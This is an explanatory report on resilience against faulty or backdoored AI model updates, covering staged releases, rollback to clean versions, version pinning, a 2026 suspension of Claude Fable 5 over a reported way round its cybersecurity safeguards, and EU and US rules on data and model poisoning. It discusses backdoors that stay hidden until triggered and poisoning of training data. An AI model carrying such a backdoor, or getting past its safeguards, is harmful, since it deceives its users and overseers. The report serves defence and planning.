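A failure in ordinary software shows the risk of skipping staged release. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Although these were less than 1% of all Windows machines, the damage was enormous because large organisations rely on Falcon. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

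The fault was an accident, but it behaved much like a backdoor, causing no harm until a particular input arrived. The update contained new rules for detecting attacks, and one of them used a 21st piece of information when the software supplied only 20. The software tried to read the missing item from memory and crashed Windows. Earlier rules had accepted any value in that position, so more than four months of testing and use had not exposed the error.

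CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of the main program, but it sent detection rules to everyone at once, so a customer who stayed one version behind could still receive the faulty rules. An AI customer could make the same mistake by locking the version of a model's weights while the provider can still change the system prompt or filters.

The computers crashed almost immediately, so sending the update to only 1% of them for the first hour would probably have caught the fault after about 85,000 crashes. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing its rules in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

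Withdrawing the update protected only computers that had not yet installed it. Many of the others could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the affected software to come back online. Downloaded AI models present a similar problem because each owner has to replace their own copy.

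### How far back is a clean version?

OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o, and it knew which version to restore because the problem had appeared with the latest update. A backdoor could go undetected for much longer. If a provider releases a model every six weeks and discovers that someone tampered with the training nine months ago, it has to go back about seven releases. Going back only one release would leave the backdoor in place and might convince everyone that the problem was over.

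The provider therefore has to keep old versions of the model, signed records of what changed in each, and the system prompts, filters and software that worked with them. Rolling back the model does not undo what its agents have already done, such as sending a payment or writing false entries into their memories. Those have to be repaired separately.

An old version may have weaknesses that the provider has since fixed. Its signature is still valid, so an attacker could try to get a customer to install it and then exploit those weaknesses. A safe rollback system needs a current list of approved versions as well as signatures, and the provider has to remove a version from the list when it becomes unsafe.

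### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off for every customer. The US government had ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related, more restricted model, Mythos 5. Nobody had corrupted Fable 5. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that the order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone instead of trying to separate users by nationality. The government was concerned about a possible way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon had reportedly warned the White House that its researchers could get past them. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic called the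 problem narrow and said the same ability was "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Pinning, which means staying on a chosen version until the customer decides to change it, didn't help customers who had pinned Fable 5, because that version was no longer available. Customers who had stayed on the older Claude Opus 4.8 were unaffected. Greenberg Traurig warned in particular that owners of products that automatically adopt the latest model may not have known they depended on Fable 5.

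Those who had moved could go back to Opus 4.8, which remained available at half the price per token. But Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their internal policies, promises to customers and testing rules before redirecting work to another model. Suppose a company has five people to test 40 automated tasks on a replacement, and each task takes one person a day. Testing would take eight working days, or two-thirds of the 12 between the shutdown and the return. If the company had tested the replacement in advance, it could have switched the same day.

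Nobody knew at the time that the suspension would last 19 days. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* quotes White House adviser David Sacks as hoping the model would return "as soon as possible", which gave customers no date to plan around. Steptoe advised against letting critical work depend on a single tool or model.

In this case, a second model from the same supplier was enough because the order did not cover Opus 4.8. It would not have been enough if the government had restricted Anthropic as a whole or an attacker had taken over its release system. A second supplier covers those cases, unless the same problem affects both. For example, if the government had accepted Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 but still considered the ability dangerous, it could have restricted that model too.

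Losing a shared model would probably be more disruptive than this episode suggests. Most customers had had only three days to build anything on Fable 5, and a good substitute was available. Suddenly shutting down a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be much worse. A provider that suspected a backdoor would have to weigh that disruption against harm it might not be able to prove.

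### How long should a customer wait to update?

After the first Miasma attack, Microsoft advised developers to pin versions they knew were good and to avoid automatic upgrades until someone had checked the new versions. But developers who wait also go without the security fixes in those upgrades.

Suppose one update in 200 is seriously faulty or malicious, one in ten contains an urgent security fix, and either a bad update or a successful attack would cost $1 million. If other people find every bad update within a week, waiting a week to install saves an average of $5,000 per update. If a customer without an urgent fix has a 0.1% chance of a successful attack each day, waiting costs an average of $100 per update each day, or $700 for the week. A delay of more than 50 days would cost more than it saves.

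These numbers are invented, but they show why a short delay can be worthwhile even when an indefinite one is not. Red Hat disclosed the compromise of its packages on 1 June, the day Securonix says the worm entered them, so waiting a few days would have protected most developers. Waiting helps much less against a backdoor that stays hidden for months. It also depends on a security company scanning the new version first, or on other users running it in the first stage of a release.

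Customers can get more of both benefits by treating urgent security fixes separately. They might immediately accept a fix to the software around a model but test new weights for a week. This requires providers to release the two separately, but a new model often combines better resistance to attack with changes in behaviour that nobody has studied yet.

For a hosted model, the customer also has to trust the provider not to change the pinned version. Sharif's draft proposes signing each answer with a record of the model that produced it, partly to address providers quietly substituting a weaker model. The record would reveal a swapped model but might not reveal changes outside the model, such as the altered prompts that Anthropic listed among possible ways of limiting Fable 5.

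### What law and official guidance require

The most specific legal duty is in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behavior. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning, which the Act describes as tampering with pre-trained components used in training. The words "where appropriate" are open to interpretation, and the article does not specify how much testing is enough or require signatures or staged releases.

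The Act, passed in 2024, originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, but the provider of the model behind it may have separate duties under Article 55. Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, and to report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The requirement to protect physical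 infrastructure should cover the kind of tampering that Eclypsium demonstrated, though the Act does not prescribe a particular defence.

Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required European banks and insurers to assess how far they depend on individual technology providers and to have exit plans for services that support critical functions. A bank that used an AI model for such a function would need a plan for operating without it.

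The main American guidance is voluntary. In July 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published a guide to secure development for generative AI that recommends checking training data for signs of poisoning before use. Its March 2025 report on attacks against machine learning classifies kinds of poisoning and discusses the limits of known defences.

In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommended using fingerprints and signatures to check where each part of an AI system came from, and preparing to roll back automatically. In May 2025, most of the same agencies published guidance on AI data security. It recommends signing data, recording its origin and publishing fingerprints of the items in a dataset, so that a developer who downloads them later can tell whether anyone has changed them. This check would catch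 a web page that an attacker replaced after the dataset's creators collected it, but not one that was already poisoned when they collected it.
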